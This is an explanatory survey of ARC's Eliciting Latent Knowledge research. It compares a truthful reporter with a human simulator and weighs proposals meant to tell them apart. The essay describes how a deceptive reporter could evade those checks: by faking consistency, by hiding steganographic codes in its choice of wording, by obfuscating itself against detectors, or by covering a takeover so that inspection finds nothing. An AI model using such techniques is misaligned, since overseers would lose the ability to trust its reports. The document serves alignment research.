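Christiano and colleagues are quite skeptical that having people inside the predictor helps the truthful reporter. A dictionary contains a lot of information about how people use words, so it could double as part of the description of the people in the predictor's world, which would offset some of its length. But a simulator describes those people equally well. Suppose either reporter saves 1,500 units on the description of people. The dictionary's net length falls from 3,000 to 1,500 and the simulator's from 2,000 to 500, so the gap is still 1,000. To close it, the dictionary would have to save 1,000 units more than the simulator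 on the rest of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues expect other attempts to exploit the overlap between reporter and predictor to have the same result, though they don't consider the question completely settled.

### Labels that are predictably wrong

In all these comparisons, both reporters match every label. When labelers make systematic mistakes, the simulator can also fit the labels better. Random mistakes, such as hitting the wrong key, don't give it this advantage, because neither reporter can predict them and both lose equally. But if labelers always believe a clean recording, the simulator predicts the resulting mistakes and the truthful reporter doesn't.

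The simulator's advantage grows with the amount of data, while a preference for the truthful reporter stays fixed. Suppose a regularizer favors the truthful reporter by 100 points of total loss, and each systematic labeling error adds 5 points to that reporter's loss but none to the simulator's. Then 20 errors cancel the preference. If one label in 10,000 has such an error, this happens at about 200,000 labels.

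AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier described the same problem with an example about strawberries. One person puts objects on a pedestal, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. The AI should learn to recognize strawberries, but the labels also depend on how she sees the object, judges it and moves her hand. If she slips and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, a rule about what makes the button go down can explain the label, but no fact about strawberries can. Rules about these later steps therefore fit the labels better than rules about the fruit. An AI that follows such a rule could satisfy it with a plastic strawberry.

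Letting the AI test its rule by experiment makes things worse. If it presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, the label is still positive. Yudkowsky considered restricting the AI to a simple, direct relation between the object and the label. He worried that a complicated enough description of the object would contain a hidden model of the person looking at it.

The banana peel example also shows that whether an error is systematic depends on the model. The slip is noise to a weak model, but a stronger one may have information about the peel and predict the slip. More capable predictors therefore give a simulator more mistakes to copy. This fits Christiano and colleagues' reading of Yudkowsky, which is that he is tentatively optimistic about handling the problem in the machine learning of the time but expects trouble with sufficiently powerful AI.

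Training could find the simulator even with perfect labels, so Christiano and his co-authors, unlike some writers, don't treat labeling errors as the main obstacle. They also point out that a method that favored the truthful reporter on perfect data would still favor it with some small number of errors. Until somebody has such a method, it is hard to say how good the labels need to be.

### How few errors training can tolerate

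ARC roughly estimates that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the truthful reporter, training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, the dataset would contain one error on average. If errors are independent, the chance that it contains none is about 37%, rising to about 90% at an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

With a billion examples, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000 errors. Labeling every example correctly would take an error rate of about 1 in a billion, and even that would produce one error on average. ARC thinks people could perhaps reach this rate with realistic levels of care and paranoia, but that taking so much care over every example might cost too much.

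Needing fewer examples would therefore help a great deal. An obvious way to achieve this is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor, but that may favor the simulator by giving it access to the predictor's model of people. The hardest cases for ELK are also those with a long dictionary, which may take a lot of data to learn.

### Keeping bad labels from mattering

Even a correct label can favor the simulator if training rewards an exact match. There are many ways to word a true answer, and predicting which one a labeler would choose takes some understanding of how that person thinks. ARC's first remedy is a loss that doesn't penalize a truthful answer for being worded differently from the label. For each answer, training generates an alternative and assigns a loss of 1 if people consider the original answer unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise.

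This method has trouble with probabilities. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it stayed, that answer isn't clearly worse than 90%. ARC's more detailed setup avoids this problem by having the predictor draw one definite course of events at a time. The reporter answers "yes" or "no" for each, and the share of "yes" answers over many draws gives the probability.

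A forgiving loss doesn't help when people are confidently wrong. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, Scott Alexander imagines someone who asks a language model for an important superintelligent insight, is told that all problems are the fault of their outgroup, and is thrilled. A labeler like this would call the truthful answer unambiguously worse. In the comments on *A naive alignment strategy*, Christiano wrote that the approach still had a lot of problems and that he didn't know whether they could be solved.

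Some of a labeler's confident mistakes are harmless. Suppose a labeler counts the chairs in a room and misses one behind a table. If the predictor has no information about that chair, the truthful reporter gives the same wrong number, so training does not penalize it. The harmful mistakes are those the predictor could have caught, so an AI might be able to point them out.

This is the idea behind ARC's second remedy, an AI critic that tells labelers how they might be wrong. If the critic leaves them unsure, they give no judgment and the example is discarded. That is acceptable as long as people are still confident about enough cases. ARC expects criticism to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict what will happen, what people will conclude and where the two differ.

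But a sophisticated enough critic might be able to make people doubt anything, which would leave no examples to train on. It could also fail to mention the mistakes that matter. The method needs one AI to report what it knows, unprompted, in order to train another to do the same. ARC hopes to do this in stages, in which AI systems that people already have reason to trust help train the next ones.

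ARC would also reserve the most thorough checking for the examples that most affect which reporter training produces. If a handful of bad labels determine the outcome, they should have an unusually large influence on the reporter's answers when the two reporters disagree. Influence functions, which use the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each training example affects a model's behavior, might identify those labels. People could then carefully relabel the examples or discard them.

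This requires someone to devise cases where the reporters disagree and keep them out of the training data. A staged theft behind a doctored camera would work, but staging only covers tricks that people have thought of. The bad labels also have to be rare enough to stand out. If labelers make the same mistake thousands of times, removing any one of those examples changes almost nothing.

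## Testing whether answers fit together and fit the predictor

A human simulator can be short and fast and still match every label. But its answers depend on very little of the predictor, and it computes each answer independently of what it would answer in other cases. Several proposals keep a penalty on length or time and add a test that targets one of these weaknesses.

### Reporters that work with only one predictor

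A truthful reporter is useful only with the predictor whose variables it translates. To tell whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. With a predictor where those variables stood for something else, its answer would be meaningless. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that stores footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with.

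They have a reason for this approach, though they admit it may look like an arbitrary hack. If we already know the labeler's model, we can also learn a lot about the predictor from a dictionary that relates the two. The dictionary's parameters could then be used in both the reporter and the predictor's description. Christiano's two-head proposal tried to get a similar saving from the model of people, whereas here it can come from the whole predictor.

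Nobody can count the predictors directly, so ARC estimates their number from how simple a predictor can be and still work with the reporter. Slightly simplified, the penalty is:

penalty = length of reporter + length of actual predictor − length of simplest predictor that works with the reporter

A second training run searches for that simplest predictor. A predictor "works" with a reporter if people find the reporter's answers plausible given the footage that the predictor generates. The test also has to cover conditional probabilities. Otherwise, the simplest predictor that works is one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen. Training might also produce a reporter that makes the search too hard, which would lower its penalty for the wrong reason.

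In the invented example below, the actual predictor is 10,000 units long, and the dictionary and the simulator keep their earlier lengths of 3,000 and 2,000.

| Reporter | Its length | Simplest predictor it works with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 3,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Human simulator | 2,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Simulator that stores a copy of the predictor | 12,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
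| Simulator that stores only the predictor's length | 2,014 | 10,000 | 2,014 |

The truthful reporter beats the plain simulator even though it is longer. The breaker responds with a simulator that stores a copy of the predictor it expects and gives nonsensical answers if it is paired with a different one. It can check this with a few random spot checks before each answer, which take little time. If the predictor is long, the copy adds too much length. But a predictor can be short and still have a huge number of variables, as when the same few laws of physics govern every atom. If the predictor is only 500 units long, the simulator and its copy total 2,500, while the dictionary alone takes 3,000. ARC doesn't find this surprising, since a short predictor leaves little for the dictionary to help describe.

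Evan Hubinger and a co-author found a trick that takes far fewer bits. The simulator can store just the predictor's length, about 14 bits here, and give nonsensical answers when paired with a shorter predictor. No shorter predictor then works with it, so the simulator's penalty falls to 2,014 even though the predictor is long.

Their repair replaces the subtraction with the information needed to single out the actual predictor from all those that work with the reporter. Knowing the predictor's length hardly helps, because about 2^9,000 predictors of that length would still work with the simulator in the example. Singling out the actual one takes another 9,000 bits, which brings the penalty to 11,014. Copying parts of the predictor into the reporter doesn't lower the penalty either. Hubinger measures length in gates of a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logical operations. Each copied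 gate shortens the description of the predictor by one gate but lengthens the reporter by one, and the comparison takes further gates.

If the dictionary works only with the full predictor, the truthful reporter now wins whenever

length of truthful reporter < length of simulator + length of the predictor without its model of people.

This always helps the truthful reporter but may not help enough. With the 500-unit predictor, the right side is at most 2,500 and the left is still 3,000. Hubinger thought such a small predictor was much less likely when length means circuit size, presumably because a circuit needs separate gates for each atom. He also couldn't rule out a small circuit that recognizes the predictor from a few of its calculations, which would reduce the truthful reporter's advantage.

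Two entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed penalizing any reporter that is easy to turn into one that works with many predictors. This would catch a simulator with a removable check. The breaker can respond by obfuscating the simulator, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can usefully separate its parts. Adapting the obfuscated simulator could be as hard as learning a new one from scratch, and the obfuscated simulator could still be simpler than the dictionary.

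ARC still sees promise in the penalty when the reporter is much shorter than the predictor, which it thinks is typical. For short predictors, it suggests compressing the dictionary as well. If the predictor represents quarks, the reporter could leave the exact pattern for "diamond" blank and specify only that it is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle. Training would fill in a pattern that fits. But a human simulator would fit too, so the reporter has to specify a family of patterns that excludes it, and it isn't clear that a simple family of this kind exists.

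### Asking about many cases at once

Comparing cases may expose a reporter that works out each answer separately. Suppose two plans involve almost the same actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only for that plan, it may well be a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues also give a statistical version. A robber takes the diamond unless the vault's AI stops him. Over some range of cases, the AI stops him 1% of the time and tampers with the sensors 1% of the time to make it seem that nothing happened, so the diamond looks safe in about 2% of cases. Some plans have an innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly reading the same location in memory, which can corrupt nearby memory as a first step toward corrupting the camera. The predictor's model includes this mechanism, so it assigns a 49% probability to tampering given X. People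 can notice X but don't see its significance, so they still assign tampering a 1% probability. Given X, the predictor therefore assigns a probability of about one half to the diamond looking safe, while people would assign 2%.

The simulator combines the predictor's footage with the labeler's explanations. When the footage shows a diamond, the labeler considers a foiled robbery and tampering equally likely, because each had a 1% chance beforehand. Across all cases with X, this gives tampering and a safe diamond a 25% chance each.

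| Given X | Truthful reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator almost never reports both tampering and safety, although nothing in the example connects them. This happens because either one is enough to explain the footage, and the simulator applies the labeler's explanations to footage that turns up 25 times as often as the labeler expects. (The 0.5% is ARC's figure. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.25%, which makes the gap slightly wider.)

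People can look for this pattern without learning how X works. Across many cases, they ask the reporter whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe, and they count how often each of the 16 possible combinations of answers occurs. They penalize a negative correlation between tampering and safety if the diamond looks safe more often than expected, and a positive correlation if it looks safe less often. Tampering and safety may actually be correlated, for instance if the AI has the resources for only one of them. ARC replies that the simulator's correlation will still be more negative than the real one in such cases. But somebody has to notice X first, and that might take a lot of work.

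Checks like these could also strengthen a time penalty. If people choose the cases at random, a bad reporter can't predict which other answers its own must agree with, because there are exponentially many possibilities. ARC compares this to a result about interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier. A single prover can work out the most convincing answer, but two provers who can't communicate need answers that are consistent for every pair of questions they might get. In general, they can't find such answers even in exponential time. With such checks, telling the truth might take the least computation.

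### Faking consistency with a smaller model

ARC suspects that a reporter can always fake consistency somehow, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. In ARC's sketch, a bad reporter starts with the human simulator's answers. It looks for a feature of the current case that would produce a telltale correlation, then shifts its answers in the opposite direction while leaving the predicted video unchanged. It repeats this for as many features as necessary.

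With ARC's numbers, the reporter could claim tampering in 29.3% of cases with X, a safe diamond in 29.3%, and both in 8.6%. The two claims would look independent, since 29.3% of 29.3% is 8.6%. At least one of them would occur in 50% of those cases, which matches the footage. The suspicious correlation would disappear, but the reporter would still call the diamond safe about 29 times as often as it should.

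To know which way to shift, the reporter has to find out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. Running the whole predictor on many cases would probably take longer than translating, so ARC suggests using a model of intermediate size instead. If the labeler's net has size N, the intermediate model could have size 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N. If running time is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 1/500,000 as long as one run of the predictor.

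A commenter on the report doubted that this reporter would win. The intermediate model may represent the memory trick, but a stronger AI could find hacks that only the full predictor represents. When people check cases with one of those hacks, the bad reporter has no basis for adjusting its answers, so it fails while the truthful reporter passes. The commenter questioned whether doubling the labeler's model would remove most of its disagreements with a model a trillion times as large.

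Another participant replied that the full predictor may not forecast much better than the intermediate model, and that a vague guess about the labeler's error is enough to remove most of a correlation. The largest errors, which produce the most suspicious patterns, should also be the easiest to find. A reporter that is slightly less consistent can still score better overall by being faster. This argument seems plausible for ordinary errors but less convincing for the commenter's hacks, because a search for plans that fool people would tend to find those hacks.

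Giving consistency more weight might not be enough to favor the truthful reporter. The labeler's beliefs contain systematic mistakes, so faked answers could look *more* consistent to people than true ones, and ARC had very little idea whether this problem rules out the approach. Hubinger expected only a modest benefit from consistency checks because a reporter could imitate people wherever they can answer and take the remaining answers from the simplest invented world that fits. He still thought the checks would help the truthful reporter at least a little, since inventing that world takes extra work. ARC called its own counterargument far from watertight.

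### Changing the predictor's state

Other tests compare the reporter's answers across different states of the predictor. When the footage is identical, only a truthful reporter's answers depend on what happened to the diamond. Some contest entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state or are hard to predict.

A simulator can pass a test of whether its answers depend on the predictor's state by using that state as a source of random numbers, as the Alignment Research Center points out. Suppose the labeler thinks there is a 30% chance that some footage hides tampering. The reporter can turn a few arbitrary activations into a number between 0 and 1 and report tampering whenever the number is below 0.3. Its answers then depend on the predictor's state but have nothing to do with what happened to the diamond. When the labeler is nearly certain,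 as in the training cases, the random number almost never changes the answer.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be continuous, meaning that small changes in the world should produce small changes in its answers. In ARC's illustration, a robber raises a screen showing a film of the room with the diamond in it in front of the camera. He takes one second on the first attempt and halves the time on each later one. On the tenth, the screen goes up entirely between two frames. A truthful reporter describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, while a simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth.

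Using this in training requires a definition of a small change in the world. Small changes in the predictor's activations are the obvious candidate, but they can represent large changes in the world. For example, a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting the word "not" can turn a safe diamond into a stolen one. The truthful reporter's answers would then jump, rather than the human simulator's. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because the world itself can change abruptly. A slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that reliably favors the truthful reporter.

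Abram Demski's prizewinning proposal goes further and uses the reporter to change the predictor's state. The procedure has four steps:

1. People question the reporter about a case and choose a "what if," such as "what if the diamond had been gone at noon?"
2. Training finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
3. The predictor recalculates everything that depends on what changed.
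4. People ask the reporter further questions and judge whether the answers make sense together.

With a truthful reporter, the change removes the diamond from the predictor's model of the room, and the recalculated footage shows an empty pedestal from then on. With a simulator, altering the noon frame may be enough. The diamond's location doesn't depend on that frame, so the later footage still shows a diamond, and the reporter describes one that vanishes and comes back. People can notice this because, unlike a reporter that reasons from the footage alone, they know which change they asked for.

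The method assumes that each answer depends on a fixed, small set of the predictor's variables. If the relevant variables vary from case to case, making a clean change is much harder. The method also lets a bad reporter use a hidden code. The reporter checks one fixed part of the predictor's calculation and simulates the labeler if that part looks normal. If the part has been altered, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded description of the "what if" and simulates a labeler who has been told to assume it. Writing the code is then the smallest change that produces the requested answer, so step 2 selects it, and all the later answers are consistent.

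Random noise could erase such a message, but a reporter can protect it by repeating it. If the message takes 20 altered activations and the reporter needs 50 copies, it changes 1,000 activations. That is still fewer than actually removing the diamond would change, if removal alters 5,000. A second reporter could also answer the questions in step 4, since it may not be able to read the first one's code. This helps only if training doesn't give both reporters the same code.

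### Asking why the answers fit

All these tests check whether answers fit together or fit the predictor, not why they fit. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining the reason. Suppose people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. A truthful reporter's answers follow this pattern because something in the predictor produces it. A simulator's answers follow it largely because the simulator searches for stories that people would find consistent.

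A reason, in this sense, is a way of verifying that the answers will probably fit. The crudest is to run the whole computation on many cases and see. A better one might point to two units in the network, one for each time, with a strong connection between them. Training would then look for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and it could penalize some reasons more than others. ARC mentions three ways to do this:

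- Prefer simple reasons, on the assumption that the truthful reporter's consistency follows from a few local facts about the predictor.
- Prefer reasons that rest on facts about the predictor over those that rest on facts about the reporter.
- Treat the reason as evidence for the hypothesis that the reporter has correctly matched the labeler's concepts to the predictor's. If a match has a prior chance of one in a million, the reason must be roughly a million times likelier under that hypothesis than for a random reporter.

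The third approach examines the reason a reporter's answers are consistent. A simulator's consistency stops counting as evidence once someone notices that it contains a mechanism for finding consistent stories. This could be hard to game, because a clever way of faking consistency would usually work by anticipating what the training process checks, and that would be part of the reason. But ARC had no good answer to what a reason is or exactly how training would use one.

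### From reasons to anomaly detection

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu, Christiano turned the idea into a different kind of test. People first use cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond. They then check whether the same reason explains the footage predicted for a new plan. If the diamond appears because of a recording, the reason is different, and they can reject the plan.

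This avoids much of the translation problem, because nobody has to find the predictor's variable for the diamond. But it needs training cases without hidden tampering, and it has to separate bad reasons from merely new ones, since a plan that protects the diamond in an unfamiliar way could raise an alarm too. A commenter on the post thought wanting to do things for unusual reasons would be the typical important case.

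*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests a statistical version, in which detectors use a model's internal features to flag cases that differ substantially from the training cases. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not on others. Because they measure only how unusual a case looks inside the model, their mixed results provide little evidence about whether a real explanation would do better.

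ARC concentrated on finding such explanations. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents the goal as combining mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs, with formal verification, which proves that programs behave correctly. The explanation would be a mathematical object that helps estimate the network's behavior, and people wouldn't need to be able to read it. This goal is motivated by what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, roughly that a striking pattern in a computation always has some explanation.

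### ARC's position in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARC adopted a concrete standard for judging explanations. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) describe the new goal as estimating a network's behavior better than one can by running it on random inputs. They motivate it with a training scheme in which a detector marks outputs as catastrophic, one process searches for inputs that cause such outputs, and another trains the model to avoid them. Random sampling is weak here because the worst behavior may be very rare. If a model fails once in a billion cases, a million samples will probably show no failures.

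This work is based on a belief called the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, says that some mechanistic method should estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer, speaking only for himself, explains "mechanistic" as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior.

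In his example, every number below 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 100 random numbers add up to 10. Sampling gives an estimate of 10/100, or 0.1. A mechanistic estimate starts at zero, based on the presumption that the two kinds of number are equally common and their scores are unrelated. The 100 known scores add 10 to the total but don't change the presumption about the rest, so the estimate becomes 10/2^30, or about 0.00000001.

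So far the results concern much simpler networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, estimates the average output of untrained networks, whose weights are random, without running them. The method calculates statistics of each layer's values, such as the mean and variance, from those of the layer before. For wide networks, it beats sampling in theory and in practice. Hilton compares this to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would follow a network through training, and he expects it to be much harder.

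One reason Winer gives for tracking a network through training is that the finished network's structure could be as well hidden as an obfuscated program's, and then nobody could analyze it from its weights alone. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training adds it. He concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type. He lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the program. If it worked, it would solve both deception and the gaming of rewards, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

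Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in summer 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. One objection to the agenda is that a search for what makes a model perform well may miss parts that matter for safety but don't improve performance.

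Christiano still expects explanations to help define training losses by the *causes* of what people observe, which was the original purpose of asking for reasons. ARC hasn't worked much on this recently because he thinks the bottleneck is finding explanations at all. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, he describes what one could do without explanations. People would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over. It wouldn't jump if the takeover also ensured that an investigation would find nothing. Asking how the vault will look on camera fails in the same way when the camera is playing a recording.

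## Rewarding useful answers, detecting a model of the labeler, and combining reporters

A truthful reporter passes on more of the predictor's information than a human simulator does, so its answers should be more useful to someone trying to find out what happened in the vault. Many entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest tried to reward this usefulness.

### Answers that help another AI

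Rewarding a reporter just for varied answers doesn't work, because a simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. The largest family of winning proposals, 16 of the entries the Alignment Research Center lists, rewards useful answers instead. An auxiliary model uses the answers for some task, and the reporter's reward depends on how well the auxiliary model does. Usually the task is to guess the predictor's activations. In other versions, the auxiliary model predicts later footage or acts in the physical world, for example by defending the sensors or tampering with them. It may get only a few answers, or it may be allowed to ask the reporter unlimited questions.

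Suppose the auxiliary model sees footage that shows a diamond and fits 1,024 equally likely states of the predictor. True answers to five unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with even odds, would narrow the list to 32 states. A plain simulator's answers wouldn't narrow it at all, because they depend only on the footage, which the auxiliary model can already see. A simulator that uses the state as a random seed gives different answers in different states, which could in principle narrow the list just as far. But the auxiliary model would have to work backward from the answers to the states that produce them, which may take more computation than it has. ARC finds the approach most plausible when the auxiliary model's computation is limited.

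Answers can carry information apart from their meaning. "The diamond is safe" and "the diamond is still there" mean the same thing to a person, so a reporter can use the choice between them to signal something else. With eight interchangeable wordings for each answer, 20 answers carry 60 extra bits. Hiding one message inside another like this is called steganography. A reporter could give the answers the labeler would give, encode the predictor's state in the wording, and earn the reward without telling people anything new.

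Allowing only "yes" and "no" doesn't remove the problem, because the reporter can answer many questions that people can't. If the true answer to such a question is "yes" in 90% of cases, it carries about 0.47 bits on average. An arbitrary answer that is "yes" half the time can carry a full bit, so answers used as a code can convey more information than truthful ones. ARC considers both channels practically always available, and proposals that fail because of either one got only an honorable mention.

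The better proposals remove differences in wording and require answers to be consistent. If the code calls for a "yes" to whether the robber brought a screen, the answers about what he was carrying and what stood in front of the camera must agree with it, so the reporter can't choose each bit separately. It has to find a complete story that matches the footage, seems plausible to people and encodes the message, which could take a great deal of computation.

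Some entrants suggested passing the answers through several separately trained models, since a code that one model uses might mean nothing to the next. One entrant conceded that the models would probably still come to share a code, though with more difficulty. Another idea is to penalize long or unpredictable answers. This discourages needless variation, but its proponents agreed that it doesn't handle the general case.

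The breaker can defeat the improved versions only by assuming that a reporter can encode a message in its choice of story with little computation. ARC calls this a substantive extra assumption, which is why these entries won prizes. The assumption is easy to satisfy if people ask about things unconnected to the vault. For example, the footage doesn't limit what might be happening on the dark side of the moon, so a reporter can freely invent events there. People can leave out such questions, but a reporter has similar freedom inside the vault if the camera may have been tampered with, because many different stories then fit the footage. The reporter can even use its answer about whether anyone tampered as part of its code, although that is the answer people most need to be true.

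*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that closely resembles the version in which the auxiliary model guesses activations. It trains two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Natural language autoencoders*, the AI company Anthropic's own account, reports that the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved. This is some evidence that useful text tends to be meaningful. But *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that the training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be legible or accurate, and that Anthropic found most of the claims in them implausible. These claims needn't be a code, since they could be mistakes that don't hurt the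 reconstruction. Either way, the vault's owners need to rely on one particular claim, and a good reconstruction score doesn't make that claim trustworthy.

### Answers that help a person

Replacing the auxiliary model with a person would make a private code much harder to use. For instance, the reporter could earn its reward by helping that person predict the rest of the footage. But the human simulator can do this better than the truthful reporter.

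Suppose a robber takes the diamond while the camera shows a recording. Someone told that the diamond is gone expects an empty pedestal and might give footage of a diamond a 1% chance, while someone told that it is safe might give that footage a 99% chance. If the penalty is −log₂ of the probability given to what the camera shows, the true answer leads to a penalty of about 6.6 bits and the false one about 0.01. The truthful reporter could also mention the recording, but the person would still have to work out what was on it. As the Alignment Research Center explains, the simulator has already read the predicted footage, and its answers describe a world that works the way people expect. People who reason from those answers as they normally would will predict the footage well.

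The simulator does need extra computation to match the later footage, and one could try to penalize that computation. ARC replies that this leads back to the case of the robber who secures the camera first, where it is possible to predict that the tampering will succeed before it is possible to predict what will happen to the diamond.

### Routing the predictor's work through a human model

The way people reason might also help the predictor. The Alignment Research Center describes a proposal in which the predictor works for a while, then the reporter translates the predictor's state into the labeler's terms. Another model does inference in those terms, possibly much better than a person could. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor uses it to finish the forecast.

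A truthful translation may let the predictor save computation by handing over work that is easy in human terms. A reporter that simulates the labeler saves nothing, because the system must already do the labeler's inference to produce the translation. The hope is that training for accurate forecasts would then favor the truthful reporter.

One contestant worked out a version with a frozen copy of the labeler's model. In a 100-step computation, for example, the predictor might do the first 40 steps, the labeler's model the next 20, and the predictor the last 40. An encoder translates the predictor's state into the labeler's model, and a decoder translates it back. At the end, the encoder translates once more so that the reporter can answer questions from the labeler's model. The encoder could cheat by translating faithfully during the forecast and switching to simulating the labeler when a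 question is coming. Training therefore randomly varies when the labeler's model takes over and how long it runs, including before a question, so that the encoder can't tell the two situations apart.

After training, the predictor can do all 100 steps itself and use the encoder only for questions. No forecasting steps are then spent on the labeler's model, though the predictor may have learned to reason in ways that are easier to translate and somewhat less accurate.

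Evan Hubinger found a counterexample to this version. The encoder could work out what imaginary extra cameras would show and give that footage to the labeler's model. In training, the footage shows the vault accurately and helps with the forecast about as much as a direct translation would. But a later plan could produce a scene that would make the imaginary cameras' footage misleading too. The contestant accepted the counterexample and estimated a 90% chance that no simple design avoids all counterexamples.

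In a related prize-winning entry, the part of the system that forecasts the footage can't see the internal state directly and has to query the reporter. When forecasting takes superhuman understanding, a human simulator's answers leave out information that the forecast needs, so the loss goes up. But the forecasting part could query the reporter for the original input and make the forecast from that, or the reporter's answers could carry hidden information. To prevent this, the entrants suggested penalizing long answers, as well as questions or answers that don't look human. These penalties might make the forecasts worse, because human concepts may not capture everything a strong predictor uses. The entrants thought the drop in accuracy could be small if a high-level summary of the situation is enough.

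ARC's general counterexample is a system that uses the human model for some other calculation. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation C. The reporter can describe a vault with a computer in the corner that is running C and whose output determines what happens next. To predict what happens next, the human model has to work out C, and the predictor reads off the result. If nearly all of the human model's computation went to C, this would be close to the best possible use of it, even though the described vault would have almost nothing to do with the real one.

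The labeled questions limit this trick somewhat, because the invented scene still has to give the right answers in training. The computer would probably have to be in a room that otherwise looks the way the labeler believes it looks. Reasoning about a computer is also a slow way to run a calculation, so the trick works best if the human model is very good at such reasoning. ARC's counterexample is therefore possible but fairly demanding. Hubinger's seems more natural, since showing somebody a picture is an ordinary way to help them reason.

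### Looking for a model of the labeler

A human simulator needs to contain a description of how the labeler reasons, and it carries out similar reasoning when it runs. Some entrants tried to detect this. The Alignment Research Center lists several methods:

- train another model to predict people's behavior from the reporter's activations;
- measure how much one has to change the reporter before it predicts people's behavior well;
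- compare the reporter's structure with that of a model known to predict people.

Each method needs some human behavior to predict other than the training answers, because a truthful reporter also predicts those answers perfectly. This behavior could be people's answers to questions they are unsure about, which aren't in the training set, or their own estimates of how unsure they are.

A proposal called "mind-blindness", which received an honorable mention, applies the test while the reporter is running. One model is deliberately trained as a human simulator, to predict the explanation a person would give. A detector tries to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's. The reporter is trained to answer the questions correctly while making the detector fail. The entrant argued that a bad reporter can easily leave information out of its answers, and its weights might even look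 harmless, but simulating a person on a real input without leaving traces in its activations would be harder.

ARC's counterexample is again an obfuscated, or scrambled, simulator. The extreme form is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two equally long programs always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no feasible test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Many researchers consider this possible, and ARC says that all anyone could do with a reporter obfuscated this way is run it and look at its answers. Milder scrambling would be enough to defeat each of the methods above.

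Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but simulation can still require less program length and computation than translation. In the earlier invented example, the simulator takes 2,000 units of program and the dictionary 3,000. If scrambling adds 500 units, the simulator is still shorter. If scrambling makes it ten times as long, the dictionary is shorter, but only until a larger predictor needs a dictionary of more than 20,000 units. The Alignment Research Center's contest rules let the breaker assume that the gap between translation and simulation is as large as necessary, in both length and computation. Under that assumption, the method fails whenever scrambling adds only a fixed amount of length and computation.

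It is less clear that training would find a scrambled simulator, because ordinary training improves a network in small steps and may never arrive at anything like cryptography. But training against a detector rewards any change that makes the detector fail, and a little scrambling may be enough. A detector used only after training wouldn't reward scrambling, but it also couldn't steer training toward the truthful reporter.

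The test can also penalize the truthful reporter, because that reporter's dictionary helps predict what people will say. And it can miss a bad reporter that does its own inference without modeling the labeler.

### Requiring agreement or heeding any alarm

Some entrants proposed training many reporters, on different data or from different random starting points, and keeping those that agree with the rest, since several reporters might be more reliable than one. The Alignment Research Center objects that this can help only if some of them are already truthful, and that getting even one truthful reporter is most of the problem.

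Selecting reporters for agreement can even make things worse. Suppose eight of ten reporters are simulators and two are truthful. When a recording hides a theft, all eight simulators report that the diamond is safe, because they imitate the same kind of labeler. Each simulator agrees with seven of the other nine reporters, while each truthful reporter agrees with only one, so selecting for agreement removes the two that report the theft. A majority of simulators is to be expected if training tends to produce them.

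Christiano and colleagues recommend almost the opposite for anyone who had to use a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train a varied set of reporters and treat a plan as problematic if *any* of them reports tampering. In the recorded theft, two votes out of ten would be enough to reject the plan. They trust the minority because a reporter that does well in training and fails later is most likely doing something like simulating the labeler. Such a reporter would answer as a person would, so it would be unlikely to report tampering that a person wouldn't suspect.

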